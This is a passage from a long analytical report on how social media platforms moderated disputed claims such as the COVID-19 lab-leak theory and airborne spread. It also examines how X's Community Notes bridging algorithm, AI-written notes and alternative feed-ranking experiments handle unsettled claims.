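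| Researchers adapted a virus by growing it repeatedly in cells or animals, and it escaped | Arguably | Most thought the virus was not adapted in this way |
| Researchers engineered the virus's genes, and it escaped | Yes | Almost all thought it was not engineered |
| A state developed it as a weapon | Yes | All rejected this |

Scientists had better evidence that the virus was not engineered than that it had not escaped from a laboratory. In March 2020, Kristian Andersen and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that the virus's genome showed no sign of deliberate manipulation, and added that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. The genome could support the first conclusion, at least for engineering methods that leave traces. It could provide little evidence about the second, because a natural virus has the same genes whether it reached Wuhan in an animal or in a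 sample tube.

Until early 2021, Facebook left such claims to its fact-checkers, who in February 2020 rated a *New York Post* opinion column about a possible leak as false. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, the company added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to a list of "debunked" claims that it would remove. Rosen's other examples from the list include the claims that vaccines cause autism and that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine. Facebook could also remove accounts that kept sharing these claims.

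The next day, a team that the World Health Organization had sent to Wuhan called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". But in March, the organization's own head said the possibility needed further investigation. On 14 May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both a leak and a natural spillover remained viable. Days later, PolitiFact withdrew its verdict from the previous September that the engineering claim was a "debunked conspiracy theory". On 26 May, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate the origin (Morris, 2021, *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*). Facebook lifted its ban the same day, 107 days after imposing it, and cited "ongoing investigations".

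No decisive evidence about the virus had appeared in those 107 days. A larger number of prominent people were saying that the question was open, but it had been just as open in February. The ban also fitted poorly with Facebook's original reason for removing posts, since believing that scientists built the virus does not lead a person to drink bleach. The belief could do other harm, such as feeding hostility towards Chinese people. But if spreading the claim when it is false does 20 units of harm, and restricting it when it is true loses 100 units of value, then under the rule from the previous part a service should restrict the claim only if it is more than 83% likely to be false (100 ÷ 120). Andersen and colleagues would have put the likelihood that the virus was not engineered above 83%, but many scientists would not have been that sure that it had not escaped from a lab.

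Read literally, the ban still allowed people to say that a natural virus had leaked from a lab. But most later accounts, including the Axios article on the reversal, describe it as a ban on the lab-leak theory, and ordinary users could hardly have known exactly which claims were banned. Facebook did not say how many posts it removed under the ban or how many of them were about a leak.

The ban probably persuaded few people. In a Pew survey in March 2020, 29% of American adults thought the virus had most likely been made in a laboratory, 23% on purpose and 6% by accident. In a Politico and Harvard survey in June 2021, 52% thought it had leaked from a laboratory. The questions differed and the news had changed in between, so the rise can't be used to measure the ban's effect exactly.

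The origin of Covid-19 is still unsettled. The earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, and a 2024 study in *Cell* found genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in swabs from stalls where the virus was also present. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. As for a possible laboratory origin, the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses, and in 2018 it was a partner in a proposal to add to such viruses a feature that helps them enter human cells. An American defence agency turned the proposal down. Nobody has shown that the institute had the virus or a direct ancestor of it.

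In January 2025, the CIA shifted to the view, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. That April, the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. The World Health Organization's advisory group reported in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence pointed to animals. It said it could not rule out a leak because China had not supplied information the group had requested, including early patients' virus sequences and safety records from Wuhan's laboratories.

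### Four disputes that ended differently

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". It believed that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or so. Specialists in aerosols (particles small enough to hang in the air) already had reasons to doubt this, but they had little direct evidence about the new virus. In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton to take airborne spread seriously. The organization then accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. By the end of April 2021, its public advice said that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols.

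Twitter's March 2020 policy made contradicting health authorities' guidance a reason to remove a post. A later version required that a post make a factual claim in order to influence behaviour, be demonstrably false or misleading, and be likely to cause harm. An engineer might have written, "The virus hangs in the air, so keeping your distance won't protect you in a stuffy room." This post makes a factual claim and gives advice, which meets the first condition. It meets the second because health authorities had said the claim was false. It could also discourage people from keeping their distance, and Facebook gave the claim that distancing is ineffective as an example of what it removed. Yet the engineer would have been right, and the post would have helped people choose where to meet.

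No public count shows how often this happened. Many aerosol scientists argued their case on Twitter throughout 2020, so enforcement was incomplete. Most of the harm probably came from the official advice itself, which led schools and offices to disinfect surfaces when they might have opened windows.

On 30 March 2020, Facebook removed a video in which Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president, said that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine was working everywhere against COVID-19. Two days earlier, the American drug regulator had authorised it for some hospital patients. The only evidence at the time came from laboratory tests and small, weak studies, so Bolsonaro had overstated it, but it was still unsettled whether the drug worked at all.

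The official side made mistakes as well. In May, a large study in *The Lancet* reported that the drug increased deaths, and the World Health Organization paused its own trial of it. Within two weeks, the authors retracted the paper because they could not verify the data. On 5 June, a British trial called RECOVERY gave the first strong evidence on whether the drug worked. Of 1,561 hospital patients who received the drug, 27.0% died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 who received usual care. The American regulator withdrew its authorisation of the drug on 15 June.

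In late July, a group called America's Frontline Doctors released a video that called the drug a cure. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube removed it after millions of people had watched. By then, trials had found no benefit in hospital patients or in people who took the drug after exposure to the virus, so the public lost little from the removal. The March removal is harder to defend, even though the claim turned out false. A service that removes unsettled claims will sometimes be right by luck, and later evidence against a claim doesn't show that the service had good grounds for removing it at the time.

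Facebook applied its "missing context" label to posts that imply a false claim without stating one. The fact-checker Lead Stories thought the *BMJ*'s whistleblower report on Pfizer's vaccine trial implied that the trial was worthless. The reported faults were serious, but the contractor involved had enrolled only about 1,000 of some 44,000 participants. The trial had counted 8 cases of COVID-19 among vaccinated people and 162 among the rest, an efficacy of about 95%. The contractor's share of those 170 cases would be about four. If its staff had missed four more cases among the vaccinated, efficacy would have been about 93%.

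According to *Viral Suppression*, the *BMJ*'s article did not include a reply from Pfizer or the contractor, and the journal never clarified that the story was about how the trial was run, not the vaccine's effectiveness. Lead Stories put a "flaws reviewed" stamp on a picture of the article and published its review at a web address containing the words "hoax-alert". It said that Facebook had not restricted the article's reach. But people who tried to share the article saw a warning, and administrators of Facebook groups were told that their group contained "partly false information", although nobody had identified a false statement. The *BMJ*'s head of journalism complained of "reputational damage".

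Around the same time, Instagram warned users who mentioned Cochrane, a respected organisation that reviews medical evidence, that Cochrane had repeatedly posted false content about COVID-19 or vaccines. The restriction ended after several weeks, apparently without explanation.

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the American presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. The emails had not yet been verified as genuine. Twitter blocked links to the story under a rule against distributing hacked material, and locked the newspaper's account. Facebook demoted the story while it waited for fact-checkers, who never issued a verdict. Neither company had evidence that the emails had been hacked, though former intelligence officials soon said publicly that the story looked like a Russian operation.

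In 2022, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* authenticated some of the emails, and in 2024 federal prosecutors used data from the laptop in Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges. The emails did not establish that Joe Biden had changed government policy to help his son, although many people who shared the story believed they did. But at the time when it was most useful to voters, the companies had restricted an accurate report that the emails existed.

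Twitter changed its rule within days and unlocked the newspaper's account after about two weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Congress in 2024 that Facebook should not have demoted the story and that it no longer demotes posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers. The earlier practice had reversed the burden of proof, because Facebook reduced a story's reach on the mere suspicion that it was false.

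### Did restrictions reduce the spread?

YouTube reported that, in the United States, watch time of borderline videos from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel fell by an average of 70% between January and October 2019. If those recommendations had supplied 60% of a video's viewing and nothing else changed, its total viewing would have fallen by 42%. Facebook reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post beneath it. That figure has no comparison group, and most people who see a link in a feed don't open it anyway.

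Outside researchers found smaller and less consistent effects. Héloïse Théro and Emmanuel Vincent (2022) studied Facebook pages before and after they became repeat offenders by sharing at least two stories that fact-checkers rated false. Median engagement per post fell by 43% in one set of pages and 62% in another. Among pages that said Facebook had notified them of a penalty, the median fall was 25%. In Facebook groups, engagement per post halved in June 2020, but the groups were by then posting about twice as often as in early 2019, so their total engagement stayed about the same.

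Removing content did not reliably shrink the audience for a subject. David Broniatowski and colleagues (2023) examined Facebook's removals of vaccine misinformation from November 2020 onwards. Facebook took down many anti-vaccine pages and groups, and some that supported vaccination, yet total engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall. The remaining content was more polarized and contained more misinformation. Followers of a removed page could easily find another, because Facebook's pages and groups are built to connect people with a shared interest.

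The clearest evidence that removing accounts works comes from Twitter. After the attack on the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company suspended about 70,000 accounts. Stefan McCabe, Diogo Ferrari and colleagues (2024) tracked more than 500,000 active users and found that links to low-credibility sources became less common, both because the suspended users were gone and because their followers shared fewer such links. The researchers could not tell how much of the decline the suspensions caused, because the attack itself may have made people more careful about what they shared.

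Restrictions on one service can also draw attention elsewhere. Zeve Sanderson and colleagues (2021) compared Donald Trump's tweets about the 2020 election that Twitter stopped users from replying to or sharing with those it only labelled or left alone. The blocked tweets spread less on Twitter, but copies of them appeared more often and drew more attention on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than copies of the others. This may simply be because the blocked tweets were the most inflammatory. When Twitter blocked the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop, the analytics company Zignal Labs found that the rate of sharing nearly doubled for a time. But an unknown user promoting a miracle cure usually can't turn a ban into news the way a famous newspaper can.

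Based on these results, demotion mostly reduces the reach of individual posts and pages, while demand for the claim remains. This is useful when the claim is a dangerous instruction, because fewer people will act on it, but less useful for stopping the public from considering a possibility, as with the origin of the virus.

### Removal in an emergency

The argument for restricting claims before the evidence is complete is that waiting can do harm. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows sixteenfold in twelve days, while a good trial takes months. In a 2021 advisory quoted by Reason (2022), U.S. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy preferred to judge misinformation by the "best available evidence" rather than by scientific consensus, because claims can be "highly misleading and harmful" before the science is settled. Some harms are irreversible. Researchers who reviewed reports from early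 2020 found that about 800 people had died after drinking methanol in the belief that it would protect them from the coronavirus. Demoting such advice does almost no harm, because scientists don't need to see it in their feeds.

Murthy's standard works less well when officials have misjudged the evidence, as the World Health Organization did about airborne spread in March 2020. If a platform removes objections in such a case, it also removes the challenge that Mill thought gave people reason to trust an accepted view.

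In *The online information environment* (January 2022), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, advised governments and social media companies not to rely on removing legal scientific misinformation, which it distinguished from material such as hate speech and terrorist content. It saw little evidence that removal would limit the harm, and feared that it would push claims into parts of the internet where nobody answers them and deepen distrust of the authorities. It preferred to leave such posts up and limit their effect, for example by stopping advertising payments, adding fact-checks and preventing recommendation systems from spreading them widely. Frank Kelly, the mathematician who led the work, said that science works at the edge of error and that uncertainty is a normal part of it.

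Later studies partly support the Society. The anti-vaccine audience on Facebook survived the removals, and Trump's blocked tweets moved to other services, but the Twitter suspensions suggest that removing many prolific accounts at once can reduce what circulates. The Society's advice is strongest for the origin of the virus and weakest for cases like methanol, where a post adds nothing to scientific debate and may kill a reader before a correction arrives. Even for the virus's origin, a service that limited recommendations instead, as the Society proposes, would still face a milder form of the same problem, because somebody must decide which posts to stop recommending.

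Emergency rules also tend to outlast the emergency. In July 2022, Meta (2022) was still removing 80 distinct claims about COVID-19 and vaccines when it asked its Oversight Board, which it funds to review its decisions, whether to continue. According to the Board, Meta suggested that it could instead demote the claims, label them or send them to fact-checkers. In April 2023, the Board asked Meta to reassess each claim. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* describes the test then in use, which required health authorities to conclude that a claim was false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. That June, after the World Health Organization had declared the global emergency over, Meta dropped the COVID-19 rules in countries without their own emergency declaration.

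### The retreat

Twitter had already ended its COVID-19 policy on 23 November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. In 2023 YouTube dropped its rule against false claims of fraud in past American presidential elections, and in 2024 it dropped its separate COVID-19 rules, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*.

YouTube's election rule treated reporting as advocacy. Reason's *YouTube Abandons Election Misinformation Policy That Censored Political Speech* recounts that in March 2022 YouTube suspended the channel of *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, because two of its videos included footage of claims that the election had been stolen. YouTube expected a programme that showed such footage to correct the claim in the video or its description. The author was a host of the suspended show and so had an interest in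 the matter. Still, news organisations often need to show what a politician said, so the rule was wrong to penalise the broadcast, even though the claim was settled as false.

In January 2025, Meta announced that in the United States it would end fact-checking, stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and let users write notes instead. In September 2025, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told Congress in a letter that creators banned under YouTube's expired COVID-19 and election rules could apply to return. Alphabet's lawyers said that relying on health authorities had been "well-intentioned" but "should never come at the expense of public debate", according to The Washington Times (2025). They also blamed pressure from the Biden administration, but Raskin says Alphabet's own employees contradicted that account under questioning.

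The retreat continued through 2026. On 9 September, Meta announced that it was testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards ending professional fact-checking there, though it gave no date for ending it. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports the Board's objection that the notes often depend on fact-checkers' work. Elsewhere outside the United States, Meta still pays fact-checkers. YouTube keeps a general rule on medical misinformation, but that does not guarantee enforcement. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* (2026) reports that fact-checkers flagged over 300 misleading climate videos to the platforms, some in French and some in Spanish. YouTube did not reply, and TikTok acted against only a few.

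The companies have mainly justified the change by citing free expression and their own past mistakes. Those mistakes are a good reason to stop removing claims about where the virus came from, but a much weaker reason to relax the rules on the other claims on Facebook's February 2021 list, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Scientists had tested that claim for two decades, and a 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found no higher risk of autism among those who had the measles vaccine.

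In November 2026, Meta let Children's Health Defense back onto Facebook and Instagram, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* (2026). Meta had removed the group's accounts in 2022 for repeatedly breaking its rules on medical misinformation. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chaired the group before becoming U.S. health secretary. Measles cases in the United States were rising when it returned.

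## Can notes from users or new ranking rules handle disputed claims?

X and, in the United States, Meta now rely largely on notes written by users to answer disputed claims. Researchers have also tried changing how feeds rank posts. Both methods use something software can measure, such as agreement between people who usually disagree, the replies a post is likely to draw, or its tone, so the company doesn't have to decide whether a claim is true. They can mishandle a disputed claim when that measure conflicts with the evidence.

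### How X chooses which notes to show

X's notes program began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since late 2022, X has shown the successful notes beneath posts under the name Community Notes.

A simple majority vote would let the political side with more volunteers publish whatever it liked. X instead looks for bridging, which here means that people who usually disagree both rate a note well. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the system, predicts each rating with this formula:

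r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here r̂ is the rating that volunteer u should give note n, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful).

- μ is the overall mean.
- iᵤ is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful.
- iₙ is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a single scale. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the prediction. If they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

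X's software finds the values that best reproduce past ratings, without asking volunteers about their politics. *Needs More Ratings* reports that the software recalculates these values every hour from about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. X shows a note if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose two volunteers write notes on the rumour that the authorities are hiding dozens of deaths at the chemical plant. One writes, "This is a lie spread by the mayor's enemies." The other writes, "Hospitals have confirmed three deaths. The search continues," and links to a hospital statement. The same 100 people rate both notes, 80 from a camp with viewpoint +1 and 20 from a camp with viewpoint −1. To keep the sums short, we set the overall mean to 0.2 and every rater term to zero.

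| | "The mayor's enemies" | "Three deaths confirmed" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful votes from the larger camp | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Helpful votes from the smaller camp | 2 of 20 (10%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All helpful votes | 74 | 70 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For the note about the mayor, the formula must give 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.9 in one camp and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.1 in the other. Adding the two equations gives a note term (iₙ) of 0.3, and subtracting them gives a viewpoint (fₙ) of 0.4. This note gets more votes than the one about confirmed deaths, but it fails because viewpoint explains much of its support. The note about confirmed deaths passes.

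X also makes it hard for a few ratings to raise the note term much. When fitting the model, the software penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that pull the note term towards zero. With k real ratings, the term becomes its raw value times k ÷ (k + 9). With 100 ratings, the two notes end up at about 0.28 and 0.46. With only 20 ratings in the same proportions, the second note would score 0.34 and stay hidden. It would need about 36 ratings to be shown.

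A helpful vote can even lower a note's score. If a generous rater from the larger camp, with a rater term of 0.2, approves the note about the mayor, the formula already predicts 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 without the note term. That leaves only 0.2 for the note term, less than its current 0.28, so the vote lowers it.

### Less sharing, but late

Notes reduce sharing once people can see them. *Needs More Ratings* cites studies that found that notes cut reposts by 45% to 62%. In one of these, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts fell by about 46% after X attached a note, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because many reposts happen before the note appears. For example, if 80% of a post's sharing is over by then, halving the rest reduces the total by only a tenth.

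Estimates of the delay vary with what researchers count. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites one analysis that put the average at 65.7 hours after the original post, and another that put it at 26 hours. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, found a median of about six hours, but it measured from when a volunteer wrote the note and left out notes that never got a verdict.

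X showed only 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Many of the rest were probably unnecessary or poor, but the Oversight Board's opinion cites a study of misleading posts for which somebody had proposed an accurate note, and X never showed the note on 74% of them. If notes cut total reposts by 12% where they appear, and appear on 26% of such posts, they cut reposts of the whole group by about 3%. This estimate assumes that posts with and without a visible note are equally popular, but it may explain why a study of the programme's gradual introduction found only limited effects on overall engagement with misinformation.

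Some good notes go unpublished only because too few people rate them. *Needs More Ratings* re-created X's main scoring program and found 178,783 unpublished notes whose ratings were favourable enough but too few, about a third of those that met the other main conditions. Among the older ones, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

The paper proposes showing a note when it has stronger support, on eight measures, than at least five notes X has already shown. On past data this would have added 35,945 notes. Volunteers whom X had picked at random to rate these notes found them nearly as helpful as the notes that only X's own system showed (85.8% against 86.5% favourable ratings). Under this rule, one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could force through 17.7%, up from 4.0%.

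### Why disputed claims rarely get a note

With 100 ratings and the overall mean in the example, a note needs average approval of about 64% across the two camps. If 95% of one camp finds it helpful, about a third of the other must agree. This is easy for a note on a scam advertisement, but when a claim has become a sign of party loyalty, even an accurate and well-sourced note may not get a third of the side it contradicts.

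According to R Street, from September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 5.7% of the political notes that people wrote, compared with 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. X also holds back notes whose early support comes overwhelmingly from one camp, even if most raters liked them. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calls the result a veto for partisans. *Needs More Ratings* cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

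Notes can fail when speed matters most. The Oversight Board describes research on five high-profile accounts that spread falsehoods during the 2024 riots in Britain, which followed the murder of three girls in Southport. The accounts had more than 430 million views. Of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots, one received a note.

A further difficulty is that a single scale of viewpoints cannot represent every division in a society split by religion, language and caste as well as party. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) quotes X's explanation that more dimensions would risk "overfitting", which means mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. An expert told the Oversight Board that the scale might even reflect a quarrel over a football star, if that best explained the ratings. The Board worries more that two rival majorities may share a prejudice against a minority, so that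 a hostile note about that minority counts as bridging.

For unsettled claims, notes have one advantage over a verdict of true or false: they can describe the state of the evidence. Human writers marked 59.5% of their notes as supplying missing context. A note under the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor who died after a vaccination could have told readers that investigators had not found the cause, without calling an accurate headline false.

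Bridging protects a minority view from a partisan majority, but it offers little protection when nearly everyone is mistaken, because agreement between camps is not evidence. X had no notes in March 2020. If it had, somebody could have put one under the engineer's post about airborne spread, linking to the World Health Organization's statement that the virus was not airborne. Both political camps would probably have approved the note, even though it was wrong, because the dispute was then between specialists rather than parties. X also locks a note's status two weeks after somebody writes it, and the organization took about a year to change its public advice.

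### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes, which human volunteers rate in the usual way. In R Street's seven months of data, 24 such accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes. X showed 18.0% of their notes, against 8.9% of human notes, and the gap was wider for political notes (15.8% against 5.7%). When Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, began tracking the programs, they wrote about 23% of the notes X showed, and it expected them to reach half by December 2026. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes X showed in the first three weeks of May.

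*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares 1,614 notes from one AI system with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters from across the political spectrum rated the AI notes higher, which largely rules out the explanation that this system simply chose easier posts. Good AI notes also take less of volunteers' time. By R Street's count, it took 304 ratings to produce each visible AI note and 908 to produce each visible human one.

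AI does less to reduce the delay. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) attributes faster notes to AI writing, but R Street found no significant difference in how long AI and human notes waited for a verdict (medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours). AI can write a note within minutes of a post, but the note must then wait for the same volunteers to rate it.

AI notes cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact especially often, so they work best where a reporter or fact-checker has already investigated the claim. They mark 44% of the posts they annotate as presenting an unverified claim as fact, compared with 34% for human writers. That label is useful for unsettled claims, but it is easy to apply to any early report, including a correct one.

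False notes can spread before volunteers finish rating them. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note by an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, which wrongly said that news footage of an October 2025 "No Kings" protest dated from 2017. People shared screenshots of the note before enough volunteers had rated it. When eight accounts write half of the visible notes, they may also miss the same problems, and rating can't supply the notes they fail to write.

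### Meta and TikTok

Meta built its notes system on X's published algorithm. By September 2026, according to Mündges, it had 1.4 million contributors in the United States and had published more than 50,000 notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in about a year and a half. More than 200 million Americans saw at least one note in July.

Mündges compares this with the European Union, where Meta still pays fact-checkers and put fact-checking labels on 49.3 million pieces of content in 2025. The gap is nearly a thousandfold, but it overstates the difference in work, because software copies fact-checkers' labels onto matching posts, while each copy of a post needs its own note and ratings. Facebook reported about 10,000 labelled posts per fact-check in March 2020. At that rate, about 5,000 fact-checks would account for the European figure. Copying also spreads any fact-checker's mistake to matching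 posts, a problem that notes avoid.

A note from Meta's volunteers also has less effect on a post, because Meta does not demote the post or penalise its author, and people outside the United States do not see the note. Meta does notify people who had already shared, commented on or rated the post, which partly makes up for a late correction. Unlike X, Meta does not allow AI programs to submit notes, though contributors may use AI to help write them.

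Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. People there can sign up as contributors, but no notes will be visible during the test. That month, the Oversight Board said it had not yet received Meta's criteria for moving from testing to a full launch. In its earlier opinion, the Board advised against introducing notes in countries at war or with a record of large disinformation networks.

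TikTok launched a similar feature called Footnotes in the United States in 2025 and presented it as an addition to professional fact-checking. Neither company releases public data comparable to X's, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many disputed posts on these services go without a note.

### Holding back posts that draw no discussion

A ranking rule applies from a post's first hour, before anybody has written a note. Li and Gao propose one that keeps X's additive score but multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1:

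S = (additive score) × σ((R − θ) ÷ s)

R is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate opens. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and equals one half when R is at the threshold. A post that people are predicted to like and repost but not discuss therefore keeps only a fraction of its score.

In Li and Gao's simulation, a gate with a threshold of 2 cut low-credibility sources' share of views by 8.1% and raised that of mainstream news outlets by 6.4%. The top fifth of posts stayed almost the same because the gate mostly reorders the middle of the ranking. They have not tested the gate on a live service.

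The rule does little about individual claims. In a test on 400 posts, an AI model rated the claims without seeing how credible the linked sources were, and the rule demoted the misleading posts slightly less than the others. The same held for 851 posts with a Community Note. Li and Gao conclude that predicted engagement carries little information about whether a claim is true. They could demote misleading posts only by adding a text classifier, which brings back the problem of judging claims.

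The bystander's rumour about the plant shows why. Under X's August 2026 weights, the rumour scores 0.14 and the engineer's explanation 0.08, and each has a 1% chance of a reply, so R is 0.05 for both. With an invented threshold of 0.10 and s of 0.05, the gate multiplies both scores by 0.27 and leaves their order unchanged. If two more viewers in every hundred reply to the rumour to call it nonsense, its R rises to 0.15 and its score to 0.24. The gate then multiplies the rumour's score by 0.73, which gives 0.175, while the explanation's score falls to 0.022. The rumour scores three times as much as the explanation before the gate and eight times as much after it.

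A minority view may benefit when it provokes serious objections, because those count as discussion. Unknown authors are at a disadvantage, because in Li and Gao's data replies make up a larger share of engagement for well-known accounts. An aerosol scientist with 300 followers would have had more trouble passing the gate than a famous doctor, even if the doctor was wrong.

### Showing people what they say they want

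Services could also ask people which posts they want and train a model to predict the answers. Milli and colleagues, whose audit found that Twitter's users did not prefer the political posts its algorithm chose, tried a simple version by reranking posts that participants had already rated. The reranked feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards the other side, but they tended to favour posts that agreed with the reader's politics.

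This drawback comes from how people choose posts. If a reader wants to see six of ten posts from their own side and three of ten from the other, a feed of only the wanted posts will be two-thirds from their own side, although the original mix was balanced. A dissenting view then reaches only people who already hold it, not those who might have learned from it. Mill's bystander, who benefits from hearing both sides, would have to ask for both. People who say they want to be well informed may still reject each grim headline, so a service that asked about single posts could show less news than one that asked about the whole feed.

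The test was limited because Milli and colleagues reordered a small set of posts that Twitter's two feeds had already selected, and nobody used the new feed for a month.

### Moving hostile posts

In a *Science* study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the live X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed hatred of the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others.

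People who saw fewer such posts rated the other party about two points warmer on a 0-to-100 scale, and those who saw more rated it about two points colder. Because the effect ran in both directions, chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the study measured feelings towards opponents, not belief in any disputed claim.

The rule is based on tone and attitude, so it would not have demoted posts by the engineer who calmly contradicted official advice, but it would not demote a calm falsehood either. People who have found a real abuse of power are often furious with the party responsible, and the rule could demote their posts along with the abusive ones it targets. A classifier might also demote news reports that quote a politician's threats, unless its instructions separate the reporter's words from the politician's.

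### Ranking by bridging

The largest test of alternative rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Researchers submitted designs, and a panel of judges helped choose among them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran on desktop computers from September 2024 to February 2025.

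| Rule | What it changed | Effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
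| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added stories on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades. The effect is small, and three of the study's ten main outcomes changed significantly. But all five estimates showed a decrease, and the experiment could not change what people saw on their phones, where they do most of their scrolling.

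Companies often object that such changes would drive users away. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which may have displaced posts they valued.

Add News put more reporting from credible outlets into people's feeds for months, but their scores on questions about the news did not improve significantly. None of the other rules improved the scores either. Seeing more reliable news may make people less hostile without making them better informed.

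Bridging treats an unpopular view differently depending on which other posts it competes with. The table below uses invented approval rates and a simple bridging rule that ranks each post by its approval in the camp that likes it less.

| Post in March 2020 | Camp 1 approves | Camp 2 approves | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official advice to keep a metre apart | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 75% |
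| Attack on the governing party | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Engineer's claim that the virus is airborne | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Ranking by average approval puts the engineer last. Bridging lifts the engineer above the party attack, which helps a view that belongs to neither side. But the official advice, which was wrong, still ranks first by a wide margin. Bridging also ranks a claim low when both camps reject it, however good the evidence. Services that adopted bridging would probably need to reserve some places for posts with little approval from any group, much as X already gives trial showings to little-known authors.

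### Feeds that users choose

Under all these rules, one company chooses the ranking for everybody. A service could instead let each person choose. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, has let anyone publish a feed with its own rules since 2023. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that uses language models to rerank a person's feed, as they scroll, by any of 78 values, such as wisdom or usefulness.

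Feeds that users choose, like Reddit's topic communities, come close to a newspaper's separate pages. A reader could open a feed that admits only checked reporting, and later one for open questions where wild proposals are welcome. The service would no longer have to guess whether the reader wanted news or debate, and the engineer's post could appear in the debate feed but not the news feed. A minority view could stay in the feeds of people willing to hear it, even if every official body rejected it.

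The same freedom also lets people avoid corrections. Those who believed that the coronavirus contained pieces of HIV could choose a feed without virologists, though in 2020 they largely avoided virologists even without that option. People also tend to keep the default. X already offers a chronological feed, but only about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using it. Unless many more people choose their own feeds, the company's default will continue to determine what most users see of a dispute.

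## What can the law require of a feed?

A legislature that dislikes how a company's default feed treats a dispute could order the company to change the feed. Whether the law allows this depends partly on whether freedom of speech includes a right to an audience.

### Speech and reach

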